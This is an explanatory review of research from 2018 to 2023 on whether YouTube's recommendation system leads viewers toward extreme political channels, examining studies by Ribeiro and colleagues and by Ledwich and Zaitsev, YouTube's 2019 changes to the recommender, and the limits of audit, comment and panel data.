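# Evidence on whether YouTube's recommendations lead viewers from mainstream to extreme political content, 2019 to 2023

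## The claim and the ways of testing it

YouTube is a video-sharing site that Google has owned since 2006. Its software suggests what to watch next whenever someone opens the site or plays a video. According to Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, those suggestions drive around 70 per cent of views, and 22 per cent of Americans, roughly 55 million people, regularly get news on YouTube.

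From 2018, a number of journalists and scholars argued that YouTube's recommendations do political harm by leading people who came for ordinary news or campaign videos, one suggestion at a time, to white nationalists, Holocaust deniers and conspiracy theorists. A sequence of recommendations that takes a viewer to more extreme content than they sought is usually called a rabbit hole. Each study has had to decide how much more extreme the content must be, and over how many steps.

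Academics had noticed something similar earlier. In *Down the (White) Rabbit Hole*, a study of English- and German-language extreme-right channels, O'Callaghan, Greene and colleagues (2015) argued that a viewer who opened one such video was likely to be recommended more, and would end up in an "ideological bubble in just a few short clicks". The claim that took hold in 2018 was about people who had not already opened an extreme-right video.

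### What the critics argued

The best-known statement of the claim is *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, a 2018 New York Times opinion essay by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. She had watched Donald Trump's rallies on YouTube while writing about his 2016 campaign, and the site soon began to suggest and automatically play white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. When she watched Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders on a new account and let the recommendations run, they led to left-wing conspiracy theories, including the allegation that the US government was behind the September 11 attacks. Vegetarian videos led to vegan ones, and videos about jogging led to ones about ultramarathons. She concluded that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st ...". She attributed the pattern to advertising, because Google sells more of it when people stay longer, and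 material more extreme than what they started with apparently keeps them watching.

Tufekci gave no counts for her own experiments and wrote that good data were hard to get because Google shares so little. Morris (2018) called her experiments unscientific in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, a broadly sympathetic report in Fortune.

Some of Tufekci's support came from Guillaume Chaslot, a programmer who says in WIRED's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop* that he worked on the recommendation engine in 2010 and 2011 to increase the time people spent on the site. Google dismissed him in 2013, citing his performance, though he says it was because he pressed for changes. Before the 2016 election he wrote a program to track which videos YouTube recommended most. A few weeks after the vote, according to The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"* (2022),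 he published an analysis claiming that the site had pushed pro-Trump videos more than pro-Clinton ones. According to Tufekci, it did so whichever candidate the starting video favoured. Chaslot later built a public website, AlgoTransparency, where visitors can see where YouTube's recommendations lead (MIT Technology Review, 2018). He also helped the Wall Street Journal with an investigation which found that YouTube often recommended far-right or far-left videos to people who watched fairly mainstream news.

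The Journal's finding is close to the claim. The election tally matches it less closely, because a pro-Trump video isn't necessarily extreme and because a tally needs a baseline. If more people were making and watching pro-Trump videos in 2016, even a recommender with no political lean would have suggested more of them.

*Alternative Influence*, Rebecca Lewis's 2018 report for the research institute Data & Society, focused instead on how viewers who trust one host meet others through friendly interviews. Lewis mapped about 65 political broadcasters on 81 channels, whom she named the Alternative Influence Network, by recording who appeared as a guest in whose videos between January 2017 and April 2018. They ranged from libertarians and conservatives to open white nationalists, and short chains of shared appearances connected them. For instance, the psychologist Jordan Peterson and the white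 nationalist Richard Spencer had never appeared together, but both had appeared with the YouTuber Carl Benjamin.

Lewis thought that critics of the algorithm had identified a real problem but treated it as purely technical. She wrote that the network would still provide a pathway to radicalisation even if YouTube removed its recommendations altogether, though she added that how many viewers such appearances radicalise was a matter for more research. Because a person can get from Peterson to Spencer without a single recommendation, any later researcher who finds people moving in that direction still has to find out which route they took.

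*The Making of a YouTube Radical*, by Kevin Roose (New York Times, June 2019), profiles Caleb Cain, a 26-year-old from West Virginia who was a liberal college dropout when he turned to YouTube for help with his life. In late 2014 the site recommended a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a Canadian talk-show host who also campaigned against feminism. Over the next two years Cain watched a series of right-wing channels, and after the 2016 election he moved on to openly white nationalist ones, though he said he never accepted Holocaust denial or the call for a white ethnostate. In 2018 his recommendations began to include left-wing creators who argued with the right in its own combative style, and he came to agree with them.

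Cain gave Roose his entire YouTube history, more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches. It shows what he watched but not which recommendations he ignored. It also goes back only to 2015, so it cannot confirm the recommendation that he remembers as the start of his move toward extreme content. YouTube officials told Roose that in their internal tests, people who watched one extreme video were then recommended videos that were, on average, more moderate. They declined to share the data.

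### Four propositions

These accounts run together several things that can be true or false separately. Pulled apart, the claim looks like this:

1. YouTube recommends extreme videos.
2. It recommends them more than some baseline, meaning the quantity against which one judges a share of recommendations too high or too low.
3. Viewers follow those recommendations.
4. Viewers change as a result, in what they watch or in what they believe.

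Few people dispute that YouTube has recommended some extreme videos. It is much harder to judge whether it recommends too many, even if people agree on which channels are extreme. Suppose 2 per cent of the recommendations beside mainstream news videos lead to white nationalist channels. That would look like amplification if those channels accounted for 1 per cent of all viewing, but like suppression if they accounted for 5 per cent.

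Clicks alone don't show that recommendations changed what people watched, because some people who follow a recommendation would have searched for the same video anyway. A person's politics can also shift for reasons unrelated to YouTube. Tufekci and Chaslot had evidence mainly about what YouTube recommends. Roose had evidence about a viewer who followed recommendations and whose politics changed, but it was only one viewer, and Roose went to see him because his politics had changed.

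### How YouTube picks videos

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016), a paper by Google engineers, described a two-stage system. One neural network cuts a library of millions of videos down to a few hundred candidates. Another scores the candidates, and the viewer sees the highest-scoring ones.

The candidate stage gives every video a vector, a list of numbers (256 of them in the published experiments), which the network adjusts during training until it predicts well what people watch. To describe a viewer, the network averages the vectors of the videos they watched recently, does the same for their recent search terms, and adds details such as location, device, age, gender and whether they have logged in. From all this it computes a vector for the viewer. The formula in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* for the probability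 that a viewer *U*, in context *C*, next watches video *i* is

P(w = i | U, C) = exp(vᵢ · u) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ · u)

where *u* is the viewer's vector, vᵢ is the video's, and the sum runs over every video in the library. The better a video's vector lines up with the viewer's, the higher its probability. Personalisation, the adjustment of recommendations to a viewer's past activity, enters here through *u*: change the history and the candidates change.

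Two of the engineers' choices are relevant to the rabbit hole claim. They trained the network on all viewing, including videos played on other websites, so a video that spreads through outside links can be recommended to viewers similar to those who watched it. They also trained it to predict the next video a person watches, because people often start with the most popular artists in a genre and then move to smaller niches. This is about as close as the paper comes to describing the drift that Tufekci saw, though its example concerns taste in artists rather than politics.

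In 2016, the ranking stage of YouTube's recommender estimated how long the viewer would watch each candidate video. The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a blog summary of the work, explains that the engineers chose this measure because ranking by clicks often promotes deceptive videos that people do not finish. They used logistic regression, which ordinarily estimates the chance of a click, and weighted each click by the viewing time that followed. Suppose one person in twenty clicks on a video and watches for ten minutes, while two in twenty click on another and leave after a minute. The first video ranks higher because its expected viewing time is half a minute, compared with a tenth of a minute for the second.

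*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) described a later system for ranking the list shown alongside a video that is already playing. Several methods now propose candidates. One matches the topic of the current video, another finds videos that people often watch together with it, and another uses the viewer's history. For each candidate, the ranking network predicts behaviours that the engineers class as either engagement (clicks, time spent) or satisfaction (likes, ratings, dismissals). It multiplies these predictions together, using weights that engineers tune by hand, and ranks the candidates by the result. The weights determine how much a like counts relative to another ten minutes of viewing.

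Zhao and colleagues also warned of a feedback loop in which people click on a video partly because the system put it at the top, the system learns from the click, and the next version favours the same video again. Their design includes a component that estimates the effect of position and removes it. The general approach lasted, and in 2023 Gilmer, Wei and colleagues were still working on a YouTube ranking model that learns several tasks at once (*Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems*).

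Chaslot's site, AlgoTransparency, states the critics' theory that the algorithm's real objective is to maximise watch time, and that this favours sensational content. The part about watch time fairly describes the 2016 ranking stage but fits the 2019 system less well. Fortune (2019) reported a YouTube spokeswoman as saying that the company had altered the algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measures by surveys, shares and likes, among other things. The New York Times reported a further change, called Reinforce, which picked suggestions that would broaden people's tastes and keep them watching over the long run. A Google researcher said of it in a talk that "we can really lead the users toward a different state". YouTube's spokesman said its purpose was to make recommendations more accurate by offsetting a bias towards popular videos. Roose thought that the algorithm did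 not inherently favour extreme politics, and that far-right creators did well because they already made long, provocative videos.

YouTube shows recommendations in several places, and researchers have not all studied the same one. Sidebar recommendations appear beside the video now playing and depend on both that video and the viewer's history. With autoplay on, the next one starts automatically. Homepage recommendations appear when someone opens YouTube, before any video is playing, so they depend more on history. Channel recommendations were channels that YouTube listed as related on another channel's page. An extreme channel could appear often in one of these places and almost never in another.

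### The change of January 2019

On 25 January 2019, a day after BuzzFeed published a feature on where YouTube's recommendations led, Google announced that it would look at the problem (Kelleher, 2019, *Up Next*). YouTube promised to reduce recommendations of harmful misinformation and of borderline content, its name for videos that come close to breaking its rules. Its examples were videos that promoted phony miracle cures, claimed the earth is flat or made false claims about September 11. The change would apply to less than 1 per cent of the content on the site and would start with a very small set of videos in the United States. Human evaluators would rate videos to help train the software. The affected videos would stay up and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to the channel's subscribers.

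The company then published two figures for the effect. In June 2019 it reported a fall of over 50 per cent in the United States, but two copies of the announcement give different measures. YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*, as it stands on the company's blog, reports a fall in the watch time that borderline content and harmful misinformation get from recommendations. Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019), the same post on its India blog, reports a fall in the number of views they get from recommendations. Views could halve while watch time fell by much less, if the lost views were mostly short ones.

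YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, posted in December 2019, gives the other figure, a 70 per cent average drop in American watch time of this content "coming from non-subscribed recommendations". This presumably means recommendations from channels that the viewer does not subscribe to. The figure compares the average for the 28 days to 14 October with the time in January when YouTube first acted. YouTube credited more than 30 separate changes. The 70 per cent is not simply an update of the 50 per cent, because the June figure did not exclude subscribers.

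Both figures leave out people who arrive by a search or a link from another website. Both also rely on YouTube's own judgement of what is borderline, which may or may not include white nationalist videos that avoid false claims about medicine and history. The posts include neither a list of the videos nor the viewing data, so outsiders could not check the numbers. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, noted that nobody had independently evaluated the numbers against records of what people did.

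The supply of videos changed too. In 2017 YouTube limited recommendations of supremacist videos, and by its own figures cut views of them by 80 per cent on average. In June 2019 it banned videos that assert a group's superiority in order to justify discrimination. A study using 2018 data and one using 2020 data therefore examined different systems and different collections of videos, and their results could differ for that reason alone.

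### What each kind of evidence can see

Only YouTube knows what it showed to whom and what they clicked, so researchers have had to work with partial data. Quartz suggested that the company could at least disclose how often it recommends each video, but got no answer when it asked whether YouTube would.

Many studies use audits, which infer how a system behaves by feeding it controlled inputs and recording its outputs. In the simplest kind, the anonymous crawl, a program with no account or viewing history opens a starting, or "seed", video, records the suggestions beside it, opens those, and repeats the process. This produces a broad map of which videos YouTube recommends alongside which others when it has almost no information about the viewer. The crawl doesn't capture personalisation, which may or may not affect the result much, or show which suggestions people would choose to watch.

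Researchers often use such a map to approximate a viewing session with a random walk, a simulated path that picks each next step by chance from the recommendations. With enough walks they can estimate whether an extreme video is within reach and how often chance alone would lead there. But people don't click at random. If one suggestion in twenty is a white nationalist video, most viewers will pass over it every time and a sympathiser may go straight to it, so the walk overstates the danger for most viewers and understates it for the sympathiser.

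A sock puppet is an automated browser or account that imitates a viewer, including the viewer's watch history, so that researchers can record the recommendations it receives. Before the test, it plays a training set, a list of videos that creates this history, such as a long run of conservative commentary. If two puppets differ only in their training sets, researchers can attribute a consistent difference in their recommendations to watch history. Observing real people doesn't allow such a clean comparison. But the histories are artificial. Few people watch a hundred partisan videos in a row with no music or cookery in between, and a puppet doesn't search for something else or stop watching when a bored or tired person would.

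Browsing panels log the pages that a recruited group of real people visit, often for months or years. Researchers can use these logs to count the audience of extreme channels, see whether anyone's viewing drifts, and see whether people arrived from another YouTube page or from a different website. As Chen and colleagues point out, the logs do not include the recommendations each person saw or the channels they followed. When someone goes from one video to another, researchers cannot tell from the log alone whether YouTube had suggested the second video. They also cannot see which extreme videos YouTube offered and the viewer ignored.

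A browser extension, a small program that volunteers install, can fill part of that gap. Chen and colleagues built one that saved each YouTube video page a person opened, including its suggestions (typically twenty), so that they could compare what the site offered with what the person chose. They could detect a subscription to a channel only if the person opened one of its videos. An extension also works only in the browser where it is installed, so it misses viewing on the phone app and on television. The people who agree to install one may not be those whose viewing is most worrying.

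Researchers can also ask volunteers to log in to their own accounts, start from an assigned video and click by a fixed rule, such as always taking the suggestion in a certain position. This method uses real viewing histories, and because the rule removes choice, differences between volunteers reflect what YouTube offers them rather than what they feel like watching. However, it doesn't show what they would have clicked on their own.

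Change in the viewer is the hardest thing to measure with any of these methods. Panel data can show that someone watches more of a channel in December than in July, but the cause might be an election, a friend or a guest appearance of the kind Lewis catalogued, and people sometimes watch channels they despise. To test whether recommendations change beliefs, a researcher would want to alter them for some people and not for others, and survey both groups before and after. YouTube is by far the best placed to run that experiment. Without it, researchers have looked for traces that viewers leave in public, such as comments under videos.

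## Commenters who moved to the alt-right (Ribeiro and others, 2019)

YouTube comments are public and show which account posted them, so researchers can follow the same person across channels for years without YouTube's help. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) collected tens of millions of comments to find out how many people had followed a path like Caleb Cain's. They also crawled YouTube's recommendations to see whether those could have led people along that path.

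### The channels

The conference version of the paper, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), covers 349 channels, 330,925 videos and 72 million comments from almost 6 million accounts. The 2019 draft had slightly more of each, including 79 million comments, and press reports used the draft's numbers.

Ribeiro and colleagues sorted the political channels into three groups. The mildest is the Intellectual Dark Web, a loose set of academics and podcasters who argue about subjects such as race, religion and the differences between men and women. Its 85 channels include Joe Rogan's and Jordan Peterson's. The 112 alt-lite channels, including Steven Crowder's and Paul Joseph Watson's, belong to right-wing activists who deny being white supremacists but, in the researchers' judgement, keep flirting with white supremacist ideas. The 84 alt-right channels belong to people who embrace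 those ideas, such as Richard Spencer. For comparison, the researchers added 68 media channels, including Vox, the Guardian, GQ and Cosmopolitan.

Two people with long experience of these channels independently labelled most of them. They agreed about 76 per cent of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. They used the alt-right label only for the most extreme cases, which makes that group hard to dispute but leaves some strong material in the milder alt-lite group. Stefan Molyneux's channel and Nick Fuentes's *America First* both count as alt-lite, so the results treat a person who went from Fuentes to Spencer as having moved from milder to extreme content.

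### Following people from year to year

By 2018, around half of the people who commented on alt-right channels also commented on Intellectual Dark Web or alt-lite channels. This overlap doesn't show that anyone moved, because newcomers to YouTube might have started commenting on all three at once. To find out which came first, Ribeiro and colleagues identified everyone who had commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos during a given period, then looked for the same accounts in later years. They did this for four periods (2006 to 2012, 2013 to 2015, 2016 and 2017) and put each person in at most one group. They did the same for people who had commented only on media channels.

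If someone in a group later commented on one or two alt-right videos, the researchers counted that person as lightly exposed. Three to five videos meant mild exposure, and six or more meant severe. The 2019 draft used "infected" instead of "exposed". The researchers knew only the year of each comment, so a person who switched from commenting on Peterson's videos to commenting on Spencer's within 2017 wasn't counted as having moved.

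The best-known result concerns the earlier commenting history of people who had light, mild or severe exposure to the alt-right in 2018, judged by their comments that year. Those who had once commented only on the alt-lite or the Intellectual Dark Web made up 37.8 per cent of the light category, 44.9 per cent of the mild and 43.0 per cent of the severe. Most accounts of the study quote a figure of about 40 per cent. People who had once commented only on media channels made up between 4.1 and 5.5 per cent of each category.

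Most of the 40 per cent came from the alt-lite. People who had commented only on alt-lite channels made up about a quarter of the 2018 alt-right commenters, and people who had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web channels made up 6 or 7 per cent, not much more than the media groups. These data therefore support the claim that Rogan and Peterson are a gateway to white nationalism much less strongly than the 40 per cent figure suggests, although many people commented on both alt-lite and Intellectual Dark Web channels.

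### Twelve per cent of whom?

Forty per cent of alt-right commenters came from milder channels, but to estimate how likely a viewer of milder channels is to move to the alt-right, we need to follow those channels' commenters forward in time. According to the paper's text, 1.25 million people commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos in 2017, and by 2018 approximately 12 per cent of them, "more than 60K users altogether", had commented on alt-right videos. These figures don't match, because 12 per cent of 1.25 million is 150,000.

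The appendix to the paper clears this up. Of the 1,251,674 people in the group, the researchers found only 619,501 commenting on any of their channels in 2018. Of those, 74,534 had commented on an alt-right video. That is 12 per cent of the people they found again and 6 per cent of the people they started with. (The 60,000 in the text is a loose lower limit.) The same calculation works for the other groups from 2017:

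| Commented in 2017 only on | People | Commented again in 2018 | Commented on the alt-right in 2018 | Share of those who commented again | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web | 1,251,674 | 619,501 | 74,534 | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| Alt-lite | 777,106 | 352,938 | 44,017 | 12.5% | 5.7% |
| Intellectual Dark Web | 420,116 | 206,053 | 14,268 | 6.9% | 3.4% |
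| Media channels | 696,297 | 214,600 | 7,809 | 3.6% | 1.1% |

Nobody knows what happened to the other half of the 1.25 million. Some presumably stopped watching political videos, and others may have kept watching them, including on alt-right channels, without commenting. So 6 per cent is the share of the whole group known to have commented on an alt-right video a year later, and 12 per cent is the share among people who kept commenting. Most of those who commented on an alt-right video did so only once or twice. Ribeiro and colleagues put light exposure at roughly 8 per cent in groups like this one, and mild or severe exposure at 3 to 4 per cent.

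Even so, tens of thousands of people in a single year is a lot for such small channels, and the gap between the groups is large. Among people who commented again, those from the alt-lite and the Intellectual Dark Web were more than three times as likely as those from media channels to comment on alt-right channels. Among all commenters, they were more than five times as likely.

The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher suggested that commenters may have moved to the alt-right by chance. If people move between channels at random, some will end up on the alt-right, and because the alt-right started out so small, they will make up a large part of its audience. Ribeiro (2019), in *Comments on "Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube"*, replied that random movement would have brought most newcomers from the media channels, which are much bigger.

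His reply is weaker than it looks, because the media channels have more views but fewer commenters of the relevant kind. Adding up the four periods in the appendix gives 1.9 million people who had commented only on media channels, against 3.2 million for the alt-lite and Intellectual Dark Web. Random wandering alone can't explain why the second group, less than twice the size of the first, contributed roughly eight times as many alt-right commenters. The table above shows that the difference also holds per person.

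The comparison can't separate the effect of watching the alt-lite from the tastes of people who choose it. The media list includes fashion and celebrity magazines, and only 12 of its 68 channels are right of centre, so it is unsurprising that people who comment on Steven Crowder are closer to the alt-right than people who comment on Cosmopolitan. Comparing them with Fox News commenters would have been a harder test. Ribeiro and colleagues never meant the media channels as a matched control group, and they dropped the word "control" from the conference version after critics read it that way.

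### Random walks through the recommendations

Between May and July 2019, the researchers' crawlers repeatedly visited the channels and videos through connections in four countries and saved what YouTube recommended. They collected 2,474,044 video recommendations and 14,283 channel recommendations. The crawlers never logged in, so the recommendations were not personalised.

The researchers used these to build two maps, one for each kind of recommendation. Each channel is a point, and an arrow runs from one channel to another if YouTube recommended the second on the first channel's pages. Arrows have more weight the more often YouTube made the recommendation. A simulated viewer starts at a channel in a chosen group, with popular channels more likely to be the starting point, and follows five arrows, each chosen at random according to its weight. The researchers ran 10,000 of these random walks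 from each group and counted how many reached an alt-right channel within five steps.

With channel recommendations, about 4 per cent of the walks that began on the alt-lite or the Intellectual Dark Web reached the alt-right. A quarter of the walks from the Intellectual Dark Web reached the alt-lite. With video recommendations, about 0.06 per cent of walks from the alt-lite reached the alt-right. That is six walks in 10,000, few enough that another run of the simulation could easily have produced three or ten.

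Even 0.06 per cent is too high, because the simulated viewer could choose only from the 349 channels in the study. Most of the videos that YouTube recommended came from other channels, which covered music, television, sport, or politics that the researchers hadn't collected. These videos made up 81.47 per cent of the video recommendations on alt-lite channels and more than 75 per cent in every group. The researchers removed them from the video map because nearly all the simulated walks would otherwise have ended within a step or two.

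We can put the exits back with a short calculation. On an alt-lite channel, 18.53 per cent of the video recommendations stay inside the study. If that rate holds at every step, the chance of staying inside for all five is

0.1853⁵ ≈ 0.0002

or about one walk in 4,600. A walk that reaches the alt-right at its first step has to survive only one such choice, and a walk that gets there at its fifth has to survive five. So if all six successful walks had succeeded immediately, the corrected chance would be about 1 in 9,000. If their successes had been spread evenly over the five steps, it would be about 1 in 37,000.

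The paper's averages give a higher chance of reaching the alt-right than the simulation does. With the exits included, 0.13 per cent of video recommendations on an average alt-lite channel led to the alt-right, so one step from that channel is more likely to get there than five steps of the simulation. This is probably because the average treats all channels alike, whereas the simulated viewer usually started from a popular one, and popular alt-lite channels may have had very few links to the alt-right. Running the five steps on the averages gives about 2 per cent without the exits and 0.15 per cent with them. The chance depends a lot on where the viewer starts, but the exits make a large difference in both versions.

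Both corrected figures exclude anything that happens after an exit from the 349 channels. Real viewers keep watching after they leave, and some could come back or find an alt-right channel that the researchers had missed. The corrected figures therefore show only how rare a continuous path through these channels was.

Ribeiro and colleagues gave more weight to the channel recommendations because they didn't have to remove any that led outside the study. Only about a quarter of the channel recommendations on the alt-lite did, and walks that took one of them stopped. But the researchers had found many of their channels by following channel recommendations for two rounds, starting from well-known names, so these recommendations were bound to lead mostly to channels in the study.

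YouTube also announced in *Heads up* (2019), a notice of 13 May, that it would remove the automatic list of related channels three days later. The list had appeared only on computers, and few people used it. Ribeiro and colleagues say they collected recommendations between May and July, but they don't explain how their crawlers could have found the list after 16 May. Perhaps YouTube removed it gradually, or perhaps most of the collection happened early. Either way, the one-in-25 result describes a little-used part of YouTube that no longer exists. According to VICE's *YouTube Commenters Shift From 'Intellectual Dark Web' Fans to the Far-Right*, a YouTube spokesperson objected to this part of the study but said little about the rest.

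Ribeiro gave a fair reason for including the list in *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"* (2019). He explained that the videos YouTube recommends to a viewer it has no information about often come from very popular channels such as CNN or Fox News, whereas the channel list stayed on topic. He thought the list might indicate how the system treats such a viewer. That makes it useful for studying which channels YouTube's software classed as similar, but much less useful for estimating what viewers saw.

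### What a comment can show

Most people who watch a video don't comment on it. Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) pointed out in *Algorithmic Extremism* that Jordan Peterson's most popular video had 4.7 million views and only ten thousand comments. Ribeiro and colleagues had already argued that commenters are a good enough stand-in for viewers because more extreme channels draw more comments per view, with "nearly 1 comment per 5 views" on alt-right channels by 2018.

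That last number doesn't match the appendix, which lists 2.7 million comments and 106 million views for alt-right videos in 2018, or one comment for every 39 views. The groups still rank in the same order, since there was one comment for every 51 views on alt-lite videos, every 143 on Intellectual Dark Web videos and every 219 on the media channels' videos. But a rate of one in 39 is a much weaker reason to treat commenters as typical of the audience.

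Munger and colleagues (2025) later found that just over 2 per cent of commenters on political YouTube write half of all the comments. Ribeiro and colleagues counted each person once, however often they commented. Still, someone who comments every day is far more likely to appear in the data again the next year, and also more likely to have commented on at least one alt-right video. The 12 per cent therefore probably describes the keenest viewers better than ordinary ones.

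A comment also doesn't necessarily mean agreement. Ledwich and Zaitsev noted that people comment to provoke, and were reluctant to conclude anything without reading the comments. Ribeiro and colleagues read 900 randomly chosen comments, 300 from each of the three political groups, and found only five that they could interpret as criticism of the video.

A rate of five in 900 shows that alt-right comment sections were not full of opponents, but it is weaker evidence about the people who moved. Regulars write most of the comments in a random sample, while most of the people who moved left only one or two comments on alt-right videos. Some of those may have been objections from people who watched a video once and disliked it. The researchers had the data to settle this by checking a few hundred first comments by newcomers.

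Movement out of the alt-right matters too, because if people constantly go back and forth between the alt-lite and the alt-right, a count of those going one way will always find some, even when there is no net movement. The paper's appendix has data on movement out of the alt-right. In 2017, 69,241 people commented only on alt-right channels, and 29,987 of them commented again on some channel in the study the next year. Of those 29,987, 45 per cent commented on alt-lite channels, 30 per cent on Intellectual Dark Web channels and 54 per cent on media channels.

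These percentages are several times higher than the 12 per cent who went the other way. The difference isn't a sign of mass deradicalisation, because there was more to comment on outside the alt-right. In 2018, alt-lite videos drew nearly eight times as many comments as alt-right ones. In absolute numbers, more people moved towards the alt-right than away from it. At most about 22,000 people from the 2017 alt-right group went on to comment on the alt-lite or the Intellectual Dark Web, while almost 75,000 moved in the opposite direction, partly because they came from a group 18 times larger.

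In both directions, "moving" only means starting to comment on another kind of channel. A person who started commenting on Richard Spencer's videos in 2018 may have kept commenting on Joe Rogan's just as much, and many probably did, given how much the audiences overlapped. So the data support the claim that a considerable part of the alt-right's commenters had spent time on milder channels first, but not that they had left those channels, let alone that their beliefs had changed.

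Ledwich and Zaitsev also complained that the study leaves out movement from the centre towards the left, and the appendix doesn't answer this. The study has no group for left-wing YouTubers of the kind who eventually won over Cain, and its left-leaning channels are ordinary media outlets. If just as many people were moving towards radical left-wing channels, the pattern would look more like a general appetite for more extreme politics than a pipeline to the far right.

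### What the researchers left open

The study's data on commenters' movement run up to 2018, but its data on recommendations come from the middle of 2019, several months after YouTube had begun to reduce recommendations of borderline content. The recommendations that the crawlers recorded therefore can't have brought people to the alt-right in 2016 or 2017.

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that they could not determine how far the recommender had contributed to commenters' movement to the alt-right, because they didn't know how it had worked in earlier years and could not include personalisation. They did insist that commenters had moved, and regarded this as strong evidence that people on YouTube were becoming radicalised. In his reply to critics, Ribeiro listed the recommender as one possible cause, along with the kind of people these channels attract and the content of the milder channels.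 He complained that press coverage had often treated evidence of the movement as evidence of its cause.

The political scientists Munger and Phillips criticized the study more harshly. In an early draft of *Right-Wing YouTube* (published in 2022), which explains the alt-right's audience by a demand that already existed, they wrote that the study had failed to show any noteworthy effect of the algorithm on that audience. The economics blog Marginal Revolution passed the criticism on to a wider readership in its post *Facts about YouTube* (2019).

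Ribeiro agreed with it. But he asked readers to take the result as a lack of evidence for the theory, not as evidence that the algorithm had no effect, because a couple of months of recommendations to anonymous crawlers could not settle the question. He went further in 2024, after working on a different study of YouTube's recommendations. In a post quoted in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024), he wrote that someone who followed the algorithm at random would "probably" watch less radical content than they usually do.

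## Recommendations shown to anonymous viewers (Ledwich and Zaitsev, 2019)

Mark Ledwich, a software engineer in Australia, and Anna Zaitsev, a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, focused on recommendations, which Ribeiro and colleagues had treated as secondary to comments. Ledwich and Zaitsev's paper, *Algorithmic Extremism*, went online on 24 December 2019, and the journal First Monday published it in 2020. They concluded that YouTube's algorithm "actively discourages" people from visiting extremist channels. Like Ribeiro and colleagues, they had collected recommendations without logging in, and their critics argued that such data could not support that conclusion.

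### Channels and labels

The study covers 816 channels. To qualify, a channel needed more than 10,000 subscribers or an average of over 10,000 views a month, and more than 30 per cent of its content had to deal with American politics or cultural controversies. (The trade news site Tubefilter (2019) gave a slightly lower count of 768 channels, with more than 23 million recommendations.)

Ledwich, Zaitsev and a volunteer who knew political YouTube well watched the channels, over 60 hours each on average, and labelled them using a list of 18 labels. A channel could have up to four labels, and a label counted only if at least two of the three people chose it. They agreed well on most labels but poorly on a few of the harshest, such as "Provocateur" and "Revolutionary". The researchers then merged the labels into broader groups. The largest was centre-left mainstream media, with 22 million views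 a day. Partisan Left and Partisan Right included both cable news and independent YouTubers who criticise only one party. "Anti-SJW" channels, including Joe Rogan's, attack "social justice warriors" and overlap a lot with the Intellectual Dark Web.

Two groups of channels matter most for the rabbit hole claim. The 37 White Identitarian channels promote the idea that white people and Western civilisation are superior. The Conspiracy channels regularly promote various conspiracy theories, such as that the moon landings were faked or that Trump colluded with Russia.

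The White Identitarian label is broader than Ribeiro and colleagues' "alt-right" in at least one important case, because it includes Stefan Molyneux as well as Richard Spencer. The recommendation Caleb Cain remembered as his starting point would therefore count as a step to an extreme channel in this study, but only to the alt-lite in Ribeiro and colleagues' earlier study.

### Estimating what viewers saw

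Every day, a program opened the channels' videos without an account or a viewing history and saved the recommendations beside them. This gave Ledwich and Zaitsev the share of each video's recommendations that led to any other video. A share alone doesn't show how many people saw a recommendation, so they combined it with the number of views to estimate "impressions", the number of times YouTube presented one video to viewers of another:

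impressions from A to B = (recommendations from A to B ÷ all recommendations from A) × A's views × 10

The estimate multiplies by ten because Ledwich and Zaitsev counted the top ten recommendations for each video. Suppose a video has 50,000 views, and 8 of the 200 recommendations the program saved from it lead to a particular Fox News clip. The estimate is then 8/200 × 50,000 × 10, or 20,000 impressions. They scaled such estimates by how much of each channel's content was political, then added them up for whole channels and groups.

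They then compared the traffic in each direction between any two groups. The group that receives more impressions than it sends has what they call an algorithmic advantage. In an invented example, a mainstream group gets 1,000,000 views a day and a fringe group gets 20,000. At ten recommendations per view, mainstream videos generate 10 million impressions and fringe videos 200,000. The fringe group receives 1 per cent of the mainstream group's impressions, or 100,000, and the mainstream group receives 60 per cent of the fringe group's, or 120,000. The mainstream group therefore has an advantage of 20,000 impressions.

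This measure has a sensible baseline, although the paper doesn't state it. If YouTube recommended every group in proportion to its views, the impressions between any two groups would balance. With *a* views for one group, *b* for the other and *V* for the whole site, there would be 10 × *a* × *b*/*V* impressions in one direction and 10 × *b* × *a*/*V* in the other, which are equal. So a group with an overall disadvantage gets fewer recommendations than expected for its existing audience.

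But a disadvantaged group can still be recommended often. In the invented example, mainstream viewers see 100,000 suggestions a day for fringe videos, five for every view the fringe gets. Among people already watching fringe videos, 40 per cent of suggestions are for more of them, although the fringe has only 2 per cent of views. Both numbers would concern anyone worried about rabbit holes, but the algorithmic advantage does not show either.

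The estimate also multiplies view counts from all viewers, including people who have followed a channel for years, by recommendation shares collected by a program with no watch history. This makes sense only if regular viewers of white nationalist videos get much the same recommendations as anonymous viewers.

### Four claims, one of them partly supported

Ledwich and Zaitsev used these estimates to test four claims drawn from journalists and other researchers. They partly accepted the first and rejected the other three.

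The first claim was that YouTube creates radical bubbles by recommending more radical content to people who already watch it. Recommendations tended to lead to channels in the same group. On centre-left mainstream channels, 51 per cent of recommendations led to other channels in that group, 18.2 per cent to the Partisan Left and 11 per cent to the Partisan Right. However, the claim concerns viewers of radical content, and on White Identitarian and Conspiracy channels, very low percentages of recommendations led to the same group. The partial support for the claim came mostly from groups that no one had described as radical bubbles. But even a low percentage can be well above a small group's share of viewing, as in the invented example.

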